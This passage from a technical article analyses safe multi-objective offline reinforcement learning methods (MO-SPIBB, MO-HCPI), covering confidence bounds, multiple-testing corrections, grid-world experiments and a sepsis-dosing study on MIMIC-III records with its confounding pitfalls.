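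Two common refinements reduce the variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, so the dinner dose does not affect the weight of the lunch reward. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which introduces some bias. However, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill prove in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) that the squared error of the per-decision estimate can still grow as 2^H. The weighted version can need on the order of 2^H trajectories to reduce its squared error by a constant factor.

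MO-HCPI therefore suits short trajectories, or candidates that stay close to the baseline. Blending a candidate with the baseline greatly reduces the variance of the weight. In the coin-toss example with ten steps, if the new policy follows the candidate with probability β at each step and the baseline otherwise, the variance is (1 + β²)^10 − 1. The standard deviation is 32 for the full candidate (β = 1), 2.9 for β = 0.5 and 0.32 for β = 0.1. If each action has a fixed reward, the gain over the baseline shrinks only in proportion to β.

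### Two ways to calculate the lower bound

The confidence term allows for the chance that the test set was a lucky one. Thomas and colleagues offer a version based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance. With n test trajectories, the lower bound is

m − s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Before computing the mean m and the standard deviation s, the program reduces every weighted return above a cap c to c. This can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid. The bound requires independent trajectories and non-negative returns, but the returns can have a distribution of any shape.

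Student's t-test gives the simpler bound

m − t · s / √n

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and m and s come from the uncapped returns. This bound assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true, even with many trajectories.

The t-test needs far less data than the Bernstein bound. Suppose the candidate's estimated gain is 0.08 and the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.1. At a failure probability of 0.10, the t-test needs a little over 300 trajectories to confirm that the gain is positive. The Bernstein bound needs about 2,600 if the cap is 10 and changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

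Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on 100,000 simulated datasets from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. With an allowed error rate of 5 percent, the Bernstein bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent in small samples and approached 5 percent in larger ones. Satija and colleagues tried both bounds, found the Bernstein version very conservative and used the t-test throughout. That finding may result as much from their cap of 0.5 as from the inequality, since Thomas and colleagues choose the cap from the data and never set it below 1. With returns between 0 and 1, a cap of 0.5 keeps the lower bound below 0.5, so no candidate could replace a baseline that scores above 0.5.

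The t-test's caution in small samples also depends on how the user scores the objectives. Suppose one day in 1,000 under the baseline includes a severe low, and the candidate would make such days 50 times as common. There is a 67 percent chance that 400 test days include none. If the user scores a day with a severe low as −1 and any other day as 0, all the weighted returns in such a sample are zero, so their standard deviation is also zero and the candidate passes. If the user scores these days as 0 and 1 instead, the candidate's estimated return is close to 0.95, the average weight of an ordinary day. The baseline's return is 0.999, so the candidate will normally fail. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to between 0 and 1 because their inequality requires it, but users of the t-test should do the same for every objective.

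### Dividing the failure probability, and when there is no need to

Satija and colleagues calculate each of the d lower bounds at a failure probability of δ/d. Let L_k be the lower bound on objective k, J_k the candidate's true return and μ_k the baseline's return. If the program adopts a candidate that is worse than the baseline on objective k, then J_k < μ_k ≤ L_k. The lower bound is therefore above the true return, which happens with probability at most δ/d. By the union bound, the probability of adopting a candidate that is worse on at least one objective is at most δ.

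For a single candidate, the division is unnecessary. The training set determines the candidate before the program uses the test set. If the candidate is unsafe, there is some objective j on which it is worse than the baseline. To be adopted it must pass every test, including the one on j, so

P(adopt) ≤ P(L_j ≥ μ_j) ≤ P(L_j > J_j) ≤ δ

even when the program calculates every bound at the full δ. Being worse on further objectives can only make adoption less likely. The objectives need not be independent, and the argument holds for any candidate that the training set might produce.

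Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proves it for product inspection, using the example of upholstery fabric that has to meet standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. Berger also shows that, under mild conditions, the failure probability can come arbitrarily close to the full level when one property just misses its standard and the others far exceed theirs. The individual tests therefore cannot be run at a level above δ.

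Drug trials in the United States follow the same principle. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes migraine trials in which a drug has to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. These trials need no correction for multiple tests because there is only one way to succeed. A correction is necessary if success on any one endpoint is enough, as with a burn treatment that could succeed by either speeding up healing or reducing scarring.

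The difference can decide whether a patient gets a better policy. Suppose there are two objectives, δ is 0.10, and the candidate easily passes the test on lows. For glucose control, the estimated gain from 400 held-out trajectories is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the standard error is 1.1/√400 = 0.055.

| Level of each test | t | Lower bound on the gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
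| 0.05 (δ/2) | 1.649 | −0.011 | Keep the baseline |
| 0.10 (δ) | 1.284 | +0.009 | Adopt the candidate |

Both rules limit the chance of adopting an unsafe candidate to 10 percent, as far as the t-test's approximation holds. With 17 objectives, dividing δ makes the confidence term about twice as wide, so confirming the same gain takes about four times as many trajectories. Satija and colleagues report that beyond 17 objectives MO-HCPI became so conservative that keeping the baseline was the best choice. Dividing δ probably contributed, but MO-SPIBB, which doesn't divide it, became just as conservative.

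The principle also applies when each constraint has its own failure probability δ_j, as in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025). If a single candidate must pass every test, the joint failure probability is at most the largest δ_j, however many constraints there are.

Simultaneous bounds are still necessary when the user wants to know the minimum improvement in each objective as well as whether the candidate passes. A claim that glucose control improves by at least 0.02 and the score for lows by at least 0.05 is true only if both bounds are correct, and either can fail on its own. Simultaneous bounds are also necessary if the user looks at the bounds before deciding how much slack to allow or which objectives to guarantee.

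When m candidates are tested on the same data, each test must also use δ/m instead of δ. δ does not need to be divided further by the number of objectives, because an unsafe candidate is accepted only if it passes a test on an objective where it is worse.

### The cost of each additional objective

Each added objective makes the test more likely to reject a good candidate. The FDA gives the example of a treatment that works on two independent endpoints, each tested with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect). Both tests succeed only 64 percent of the time. With ten independent objectives at the same power, all ten tests succeed about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10).

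To bring the overall chance back to 80 percent, each of the ten tests needs about 98 percent power, which takes roughly 2.2 times as many trajectories at a level of 0.05. Dividing δ lowers the overall chance much further. If each test uses 0.005 instead of 0.05 with the same amount of data, its power falls from 80 to about 46 percent, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 2,000.

These figures are for independent tests. In MO-HCPI all objectives share the same importance weights, so if the weights cause most of the noise, the estimates tend to rise and fall together and the loss of power is smaller. Even so, the FDA advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two endpoints, and it does not accept raising the significance level to 6 or 7 percent to compensate.

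The test is even harder to pass on an objective that the candidate leaves unchanged. The true gain is zero, so the lower bound reaches the baseline's return with a probability of only about δ. The test that Satija and colleagues use has no slack, so in practice a candidate must be demonstrably better on every objective, even though the requirement is only that it be no worse. Lowering the threshold from μ_k to μ_k − ζ solves this, but the slack ζ may have to be large. With a standard error of 0.055 and δ at 0.10, an unchanged objective needs a slack of about 0.12 to pass 80 percent of the time.

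Users who find this too strict can instead limit the expected harm, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does. Such bounds are tighter on average but allow occasional violations.

### Two gaps in the 2021 implementation

The proof for MO-HCPI assumes that the program tests a single candidate and that the baseline's return is known. The implementation satisfies neither assumption, but MO-HCPI still failed less often than its stated failure rate in the grid-world experiment.

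Satija and colleagues blend the candidate with the baseline in ten proportions, from no baseline to 90 percent baseline. They test all ten blends on the same held-out data and adopt the best one that passes. Each unsafe blend passes with probability at most δ/d, so the proven limit on the probability of adopting an unsafe blend is 10δ/d. With two objectives (d = 2) and δ = 0.10, that limit is 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

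The actual failure rate is probably much lower, because the ten tests are closely related. Suppose each trajectory has a single decision and the program compares each weighted return with the return recorded on the same trajectory. If a blend contains a share β of the candidate, its true gain, estimated gain and standard deviation are all β times those of the full candidate. All ten blends then pass or fail together, so the failure probability is the same as for one test. With several decisions, the weights multiply and this no longer holds exactly. A blend can even be worse than both of the policies it combines. For example, if a smaller lunch dose is safe only with a different dinner dose, a policy that chooses between the old and new doses separately at each meal will sometimes combine them unsafely.

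Thomas and colleagues choose the blend proportion by cross-validation within the training set and test only the resulting policy. In the worked example, this keeps the lower bound at +0.009, whereas testing each of ten blends at 0.01 would lower it to −0.048.

The other gap is that the threshold μ_k is the baseline's average return in the records, so it is too low if the baseline happened to do badly in those months. Thomas and colleagues also used an empirical estimate in their 2015 experiments, but their guarantee is only relative to the threshold the user supplies, whether or not it equals the baseline's true return.

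The effect of ignoring the error in the baseline's estimate depends on the data. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.1 for the candidate's weighted returns and 0.3 for the baseline's returns, with 400 separate trajectories for each policy. The true failure probability is about 10.8 percent instead of 10. If the two sets of returns are equally noisy, which is more likely when the candidate is close to the baseline, the probability is about 18 percent. If both estimates come from the same trajectories, their errors partly cancel and the test can be stricter than intended.

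In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by calculating the confidence term from the difference between the two policies on each record. They study single decisions, such as whether to send someone a text message, but the same calculation works for trajectories. It can also be much more precise. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the weighted returns and 0.4 for the recorded returns, and the correlation between them is 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.22. A candidate identical to the baseline has a difference of zero on every record, so it passes, whereas MO-HCPI's test would reject it.

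Closing both gaps makes a single use of the method sound, but the risk still accumulates if a clinic repeats the procedure. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound on the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. If a clinic updates a patient's doses every month at δ = 0.05, the bound for the year is 60 percent. To keep the yearly risk to at most 5 percent, the clinic would have to run each monthly test with δ at about 0.004.

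## The grid-world experiment, where the true values are known

Satija and colleagues first tested MO-SPIBB and MO-HCPI on simulated grids, where a program can calculate the exact return of any policy. They could therefore check whether the methods avoid harmful policies. Patient records alone don't allow this check, because the true return of an untried policy is unknown.

### The grids and the methods compared

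Each grid has 10 by 10 cells. An agent starts in the bottom-right corner and tries to reach the top-left one by moving up, down, left or right. The simulator draws a random success probability for each cell and direction, and the agent stays put when a move fails. Each cell has a 30 percent chance of being a pit. One reward signal gives +1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The other gives −1 for every action the agent takes in a pit. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and γ is 0.99.

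For each grid, Satija and colleagues calculated the best policy that spent no more than two steps in pits on average. The baseline followed this policy with weight ρ and moved at random with weight 1 − ρ, where ρ was 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. It generated datasets of 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. The user's weights λ were 0 or 1 for each reward. With 100 random grids and 12 combinations of λ and ρ, each method had 1,200 runs at each dataset size. The failure probability δ was 0.1 in the main experiment.

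MO-HCPI used a doubly robust estimator, which predicts returns with an estimated model and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. Satija and colleagues compared the two methods with three others:

- The weighted sum picks the policy with the highest weighted return in the estimated model and has no other protection.
- The constrained weighted sum adds the advantage constraints of MO-SPIBB but not its budget on change.
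- The Lagrangian method limits each cost to a fixed threshold. It comes from Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*.

Improvement is the gain in the weighted return over the baseline. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the new policy's true return is below the baseline's on at least one objective. This measure allows no slack, so it is stricter than MO-SPIBB's guarantee. Keeping the baseline counts as a success here too.

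### How often each method failed

The weighted sum failed often at every dataset size. More data cannot fix this, because the method would give up return on one objective to gain on the other even with a perfect model. If every move succeeds, the shortest route takes 18 steps and has a return of about 827 on the goal objective. A two-step detour lowers that by about 18, whereas a step in a pit reduces the pit return by at most 1. The best policy under equal weights will therefore cross several pits to avoid a short detour. If all the weight is on pits, reaching the goal adds nothing to the weighted sum.

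The constrained weighted sum failed often on small datasets and less often on large ones. Its constraints are meant to prevent it from sacrificing any objective, but their reliability depends on how accurate the estimated advantages are. With ten trajectories, those estimates are based on at most 2,000 steps, or an average of at most five for each of the 400 state-action pairs.

MO-SPIBB and MO-HCPI kept their failure rates below 10 percent at every dataset size, and their improvement grew with dataset size. MO-SPIBB failed more often when ε, which limits how much the policy can change, was 1.0 than when it was 0.1.

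In a further comparison, Satija and colleagues tuned both methods for each combination of weights and ρ. They tried eight values of ε from 0.0001 to 5 for MO-SPIBB and five importance-sampling estimators for MO-HCPI. With this tuning, MO-SPIBB improved more than MO-HCPI on the same data, and its failure rate stayed below 10 percent. Nadjahi and colleagues had found the same pattern with a single objective.

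Much of MO-SPIBB's advantage probably comes from needing no importance weights, which can become very large over long trajectories. At ρ = 0.1, the baseline makes the best policy's move with probability only 0.325. A candidate that always makes that move gets an importance weight of about 3.1 per step, which multiplies to about 600 million over 18 steps. The doubly robust estimator reduces the resulting noise but cannot remove it.

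Satija and colleagues tuned the settings by running each one on a single grid, dropping those that failed there according to the true returns, and keeping the one with the largest improvement. A real user, such as a hospital, can't check a policy's true return in this way. The check is also weak, since a setting that fails on 30 percent of grids has a 70 percent chance of passing on a randomly chosen grid. The results with fixed settings are therefore better evidence of safety than those with tuned settings.

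The reported failure rates are also averages over many grids, with one dataset per grid for each combination. The confidence guarantee is stronger because it limits the failure rate in each environment. A method that always failed on 5 percent of grids and never failed on the rest would pass this test but violate the guarantee.

### The Lagrangian method and concentrability

The Lagrangian method assigns a weight to each constrained cost, such as time spent in pits. In each round it learns the policy that minimizes the main cost plus the weighted constrained costs, estimates that policy's constrained costs from the data, and raises the weight on any that exceed their thresholds. It stops when further changes to the policy or the weights would make almost no difference. It returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the user draws one at random and follows it. The thresholds therefore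 apply to the average over the mixture, and a single policy in it may exceed them.

In the grid experiment this method had a high failure rate, especially on small datasets. Satija and colleagues blame its reliance on concentrability, an assumption about how well the baseline covers the environment. The assumption is that, for some constant K, no policy, even one that changes over time, would reach any state-action pair more than K times as often as the baseline does. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall has the form C / (1 − γ)^(3/2), where C depends on K. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 1,000 times C.

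The ratio can be very large even for a baseline that tries every action. At ρ = 0.9, the baseline has a 0.025 probability of choosing a given move that the best policy never makes. It makes three such moves in a row once in 64,000 attempts, but another policy could make them every time. Unless the baseline often reaches the same cell by another route, the ratio there is about 64,000. If the baseline never takes some action, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. Nobody can calculate the constant without knowing the environment.

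This explains why the Lagrangian method has no useful guarantee here, but probably not why it fails most on small datasets. The constant depends on the baseline and the environment, so it is the same for 10 trajectories as for 2,000. A more direct cause is that the algorithm of Le and colleagues compares estimated costs with the thresholds without a margin for error. If the few recorded visits to a cell make a route look free of pits, the method treats the route as safe. On small datasets, none of the settings that Satija and colleagues tried gave a low failure rate, even when the Lagrange multipliers and policies had converged, because the method had solved a problem based on wrong estimates.

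### The proven slack at these settings

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, every policy satisfies the bound in Proposition 3.1, so the theorem does not explain MO-SPIBB's low failure rate. The proposition allows each objective to fall short by ε V_max / (1 − γ), which is 10 V_max at these values. Every return lies between −V_max and V_max, so no policy can be worse than another by more than 2 V_max.

A smaller ε gives a meaningful bound but leaves almost no room for change. With 100 states, four actions and δ at 0.1, the error function for a pair with N records is

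e = √( (2 / N) · ln( 2 · 100 · 4 · 2^100 / 0.1 ) ) = 12.5 / √N

If two actions each have N records, moving a share u of the probability from one to the other uses 2eu of the budget. The table gives the largest possible shift in one state for 5 and 1,000 records per action, the most that 10 and 2,000 trajectories, respectively, can provide on average.

| ε | Proven slack | Largest shift, 5 records | Largest shift, 1,000 records |
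|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 V_max | 0.009% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | V_max | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 V_max | 0.9% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 100 V_max | 9% | no limit |

With ε at 1.0 and more than about 630 records per action, the budget has no effect, and MO-SPIBB becomes the constrained weighted sum. This is consistent with the higher failure rate at that setting. A slack of a tenth of V_max would allow a shift of about one part in 800, even with the largest dataset.

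The original SPIBB, with its fixed threshold N∧, has the same difficulty. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, solve its bound for the number of records that each state-action pair needs before the policy may change there. Since nobody knows the estimated gain before seeing the data, they set it to zero:

N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ )

For a grid with 100 states and four actions, a slack ζ of 0.1 V_max and δ at 0.1, this gives

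N∧ = 32 / (0.1² · 0.01²) · 78.3 = 32,000,000 · 78.3 ≈ 2.5 billion

Reaching this number for all 400 pairs would take a trillion steps. The largest dataset in the experiment has at most 400,000.

Part of this number is avoidable because the term 2^|X| allows for actions that can lead to any state, whereas a move on the grid has only two possible outcomes. Wienhöft and colleagues replace each action that has many outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps. The first step determines whether the first state comes next, and if it doesn't, the second step determines whether the second state does, and so on. The chain has the same probabilities and returns as the original action, and it appears only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change. In Engelen and colleagues' version, the logarithm becomes ln(8 |X|² |A|² / δ), and the requirement for the grid falls to about 520 million. The reduction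 grows with the number of states. With 10,000 states, the requirement would be about 820 million instead of 220 billion.

Most of the guarantee's remaining conservatism comes from the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 here. The proof assumes that errors are as large as possible and harmful at every visit, over a horizon of about 100 steps. In a real dataset, some errors are small and others favor the baseline, so they partly cancel.

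Scholl and colleagues measured this gap on the Wet Chicken problem, which has 25 states and five actions. Their baseline had a return of 29.5, and they chose settings that guarantee a return of at least 21.5, only slightly more than the 20.7 a random policy gets. Even for this weak guarantee, the original SPIBB would need about 2.1 million records per state-action pair by the formula above (Scholl and colleagues put it at 1.8 million). They left the original SPIBB out of the test because it would only have returned the baseline policy.

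They tested their repaired Soft-SPIBB, the single-objective method most similar to MO-SPIBB, with error functions from both Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality. They also tested DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action value and penalizes uncertain actions. The table gives the average return in the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs.

| Recorded steps | Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB, Bernstein | DUIPI | Lower bound for DUIPI |
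|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds had to hold in at least 99 percent of runs, and they held in all of them. On average, the worst runs of Soft-SPIBB matched or beat the baseline, although the guarantee allowed a loss of 8. The Bernstein version improved more under the same guarantee because it uses the observed variance. DUIPI had much tighter bounds, but they assume normally distributed action values and ignore correlations between state-action pairs. DUIPI also needed hundreds of thousands of steps before it changed the policy much.

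On this evidence, users of MO-SPIBB should test ε in simulation. The theorem gives no reason to expect safety on a different kind of problem when ε is set to allow a useful amount of change to the policy.

### Why improvement stops beyond 17 objectives

Satija and colleagues also increased the number of objectives by adding more kinds of pit, each with its own penalty. They put all the weight on reaching the goal, relaxed the limit so that the best policy could spend up to ten steps in each kind of pit, and ran the test on 10 random grids. With up to 17 objectives (the goal and 16 kinds of pit), MO-SPIBB could still improve on the baseline with a failure rate below 10 percent for some value of ε. With more objectives, both methods mostly kept the baseline.

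Statistical error cannot explain this, since the number of objectives barely affects the error function. The geometry of the constraints explains it better. In each state of the grid, a policy consists of four probabilities that sum to 1, so it can change in only three independent directions. Each objective's advantage constraint rules out the half of all possible changes that lower the average advantage on that objective. The policy can change only in directions that every constraint permits.

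If the constraints pointed in random directions, a result known as Wendel's theorem would give the chance that such a direction exists. For d objectives and three dimensions it is

( 1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 ) / 2^(d − 1)

The chance that a state has room for improvement is 100 percent with two or three objectives, 69 percent with five, 9 percent with ten and 0.2 percent with 17. At 0.2 percent per state, a grid of 100 independent states would have no room for improvement about four times out of five.

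Many objectives on the grid favor the same changes, because a faster route to the goal leaves less time to step into any kind of pit. This may be why improvement remained possible for as long as it did. Although the constraints are not random, the calculation still shows why collecting more data would not help much. With perfect estimates, the constraints would be exact but would still conflict.

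MO-HCPI has the same problem, because its candidate must meet the same advantage constraints even before the held-out test.

Allowing a small estimated loss η on each objective in each state would permit some policy changes that are now ruled out, but it would add η / (1 − γ), here 100η, to the slack. Grouping similar outcomes into one objective would also help, though the guarantee would then cover only their total.

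### Recent ways to need less data

Work from 2025 and 2026 has greatly reduced the data that safe policy improvement needs in practice, but only for a single objective. Engelen and colleagues tested two techniques, pooling records and removing actions, on 1,024 datasets of each size. Pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid world and on rock-paper-scissors. Removing any action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's guaranteed outcome cut it by about as much on two other problems.

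Pooling adds a risk, because one wrong estimate affects every pair in the pool. On three of the five problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and by more than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 records reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors. Even with the higher threshold, the proven slack remained large, at 19 points for a game of 20 rounds.

Neither technique would transfer directly to Satija and colleagues' experiment. Their simulator draws a separate success probability for every cell and direction, so data from different cells or directions can't be pooled. Removing actions is also riskier with several objectives, because a move that is useless for reaching the goal may be the only way around a pit. A program would have to keep every action that could help with any of the guaranteed objectives.

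Galesloot and colleagues use a shield to reduce the amount of data needed. The shield is a rule that bans actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. They use the records to calculate an interval for each transition probability, and find the worst-case risk of each action within those intervals. The shield also applies to the baseline, so the program no longer falls back on dangerous actions when data are scarce.

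The experiments compared shielded and ordinary SPIBB on four problems, with 1,000 runs each. The shielded version generally did better on small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. On a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. However, shielding requires the user to know in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

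A shield sets an absolute limit on risk, but improvement is then guaranteed only over the shielded baseline. If the shield blocks a risky but high-reward action, the new policy may receive less reward than the original baseline did. To satisfy the joint requirement, a program would still have to compare the shielded policy with the original baseline on every objective.

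## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Satija and colleagues also tried their methods on real hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors in intensive care treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they have to keep adjusting both doses. The aim was to learn a dosing policy that keeps more patients alive without relying on treatments that doctors almost never used.

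### The data and the two objectives

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and cover 20,954 patients, of whom 2,888 (14 percent) died. The setup largely follows the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. The study divides each stay into four-hour steps and describes the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm groups these descriptions into 750 states. The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The baseline policy is the clinicians' own practice, and γ is 0.99.

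One reward signal gives +100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The other gives −10 for every treatment that appears fewer than 10 times in the training data for the patient's current state. This penalty is meant to steer the policy away from treatments whose effects can't be estimated reliably from the data, even though they aren't necessarily harmful.

Earlier studies deleted rare treatments from the data. Satija and colleagues object that there is no clear cut-off for "rare" and that some rare treatments may be essential to a better policy. To test this, they deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 records in its state. A conventional algorithm that maximized only survival then had an estimated survival return of 11.26, far below the clinicians' 65.95. Their approach, which treated rarity as a separate objective, reached 86.75.

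This deletion was severe. The training data contain roughly 210,000 steps, or about 280 per state, so a typical state could keep at most two of its 25 treatments. The result shows that deleting this many treatments does harm, but Satija and colleagues report no such test at the cut-off of 10 used in their main experiment.

### Results for three sets of weights

Satija and colleagues split the patients at random ten times, using 70 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing. The table gives the average returns on the test patients, estimated with the doubly robust estimator. The rare-treatment return has its sign reversed, so lower is better.

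| Weights (survival, rarity) | Method | Survival return | Rare-treatment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| 1, 0 | Weighted sum | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| 1, 0 | Constrained weighted sum | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| 1, 0 | MO-SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| 1, 0 | MO-HCPI | 65.95 | 13.37 |
| 1, 1 | Weighted sum | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| 1, 1 | Constrained weighted sum | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| 1, 1 | MO-SPIBB | 86.77 | 2.53 |
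| 1, 1 | MO-HCPI | 86.37 | 2.58 |
| 0, 1 | Weighted sum | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | Constrained weighted sum | 76.05 | 0.07 |
| 0, 1 | MO-SPIBB | 76.07 | 0.07 |
| 0, 1 | MO-HCPI | 76.54 | 0.09 |

The weighted sum has the highest survival return when all the weight is on survival, but it doubles the rare-treatment return. MO-SPIBB stays within both constraints and gains 1.33 points of survival, about 1.5 times the standard deviation across the ten splits. When all the weight is on rarity, the weighted sum does worse than the clinicians on survival, while the other three methods do better.

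MO-SPIBB has a much higher survival return with equal weights than when survival is the only goal, because of the limit on change, ε. With all the weight on survival, the reported scores are those for ε = 0.01, which permits very little change. With equal weights, the scores are identical to those with no limit, so MO-SPIBB had become the constrained weighted sum, and its limit on change did not contribute to the large gain. The plain weighted sum also satisfied both constraints here, which Satija and colleagues call a rare case of weights that suit every method.

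In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The conventional policy recommends vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, with a large dose in 295. MO-SPIBB recommends them in 93 with equal weights and in 134 with all the weight on rarity.

Unlike the conventional policy, those two MO-SPIBB policies were rewarded for avoiding rare treatments. A fairer comparison would include the weighted sum with equal weights, whose rare-treatment return is slightly lower than MO-SPIBB's. The counts show that the new policies are closer to usual practice, which is reassuring, but not that patients would do better.

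### Why the results carry no confidence level

Satija and colleagues ran MO-SPIBB with δ = 1.0, which gives no guarantee, and tuned ε on the validation patients. The theorem also allows too much slack to be useful. Even at ε = 0.01, survival return could drop by 100 points, from 64.78 to about −35.

MO-HCPI's survival return of 65.95 is the same figure that Satija and colleagues give for the clinicians in the deletion experiment, which suggests that MO-HCPI returned the baseline. Its reported standard deviation is 0.00 in every row, although the clinicians' return varies by 0.90 across the splits. The MO-HCPI figures therefore seem to come from a single split, and the apparent gain over 64.78 is probably just the difference between that split and the average.

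With equal weights, MO-HCPI did return a new policy, and it was the same one for every δ from 0.1 to 0.9. This result has the best statistical support in the experiment, but it is still subject to the gaps in the implementation and depends on the off-policy estimates being right.

Those estimates are doubtful. Survivors stayed about 57 hours on average, or 14 steps, and a reward of 100 after 14 steps is about 88 when discounted to the start of the stay. A return of 97.68 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care after about half a day. MO-SPIBB's 86.77 is possible, but it implies that mortality would fall from 14 percent to around 1 percent, which better dosing alone seems unlikely to achieve.

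Whether a policy passes can also depend on the estimator. With all the weight on survival, the constrained weighted sum has a rare-treatment return of 15.18 under the doubly robust estimator, which is worse than the clinicians' 13.58. Under a weighted version of the same estimator, its return is 13.56, which just passes. MO-SPIBB with ε = 0.1 passes under the doubly robust estimator with 12.30 but fails under the weighted version with 13.80.

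Satija and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are only a proxy and that the policies should not be treated as ready for use. They also note that their guarantees assume the clusters have the Markov property. This assumption fails if a cluster leaves out history that affects a patient's outlook, such as whether the patient has been deteriorating for days.

### Hidden reasons for treatment

Doctors may also choose a treatment for reasons that are missing from the data. A patient may look much sicker than the measurements suggest, so the doctor treats more aggressively. If the patient dies, the program records a death after aggressive treatment. An unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and outcome is called a hidden confounder.

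Suppose one cluster contains 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill, and the data do not distinguish the two groups.

| | Severely ill | Mildly ill |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressors | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Death rate with vasopressors | 40% | 8% |
| Death rate without | 50% | 10% |

Vasopressors reduce deaths in both groups. In the pooled records, however, 33.6 percent of treated patients died, compared with 18 percent of untreated patients. Never giving vasopressors would raise the overall death rate from 25.8 percent to 30 percent, but a program using the pooled records would estimate that it would lower the rate to 18 percent.

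Neither method protects against this error. Both choices have 500 records, so the rarity objective penalizes neither, and MO-SPIBB's limit on change loosens as records accumulate. MO-HCPI's held-out patients were treated by the same doctors, so the harmful policy looks good on them too, and more data would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

Copying the baseline isn't entirely safe either. For this cluster, the program can use only the fact that half the patients received vasopressors. If it gives them to half the patients regardless of severity, 27 percent die, compared with 25.8 percent under the doctors, who could tell which patients needed them.

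Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that policies learned from real sepsis data were biased against aggressive treatment because the patients who received more of it were more likely to die. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost none of those patients had gone untreated, so the algorithm had no evidence that minimal treatment would fail.

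The conventional policy of Satija and colleagues erred in the other direction, by giving too many vasopressors. In both cases the algorithm favored something doctors rarely do in that situation, so penalizing rare choices should help. The penalty does not help when the misleading treatment is common. For example, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that learned policies can copy the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients and apply it to patients who could recover, and that standard evaluation does not detect this.

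Off-policy evaluation can give high scores to policies that make such mistakes. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors nearly always treat them, so the records of those who died get importance weights close to zero. Most of the deaths then barely affect the estimate, and the policy looks excellent. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which both importance sampling and a learned model overestimated the value of a policy that performed poorly in a sepsis simulator.

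Recent work has improved off-policy evaluation without removing this problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) corrects for rewards that are missing for reasons related to their value. The method was tested on 13,943 MIMIC-III patients by hiding some of the recorded rewards and comparing the results with an estimate that used all of them. This shows whether the method can fill gaps in the records, but not whether the complete records give the right answer. *EHR-MPC* (2026) recommends checking off-policy estimates against a simulation learned from the data, since agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. But the two can agree and still be wrong if both come from the same confounded records.

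### Errors from the four-hour steps

Dividing the records into four-hour windows causes another problem. The description of a patient in a window can include measurements taken after the treatment paired with it started. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and the pressure is normal for the rest of the window. The data then show a doctor giving vasopressors to a patient whose average blood pressure is nearly normal.

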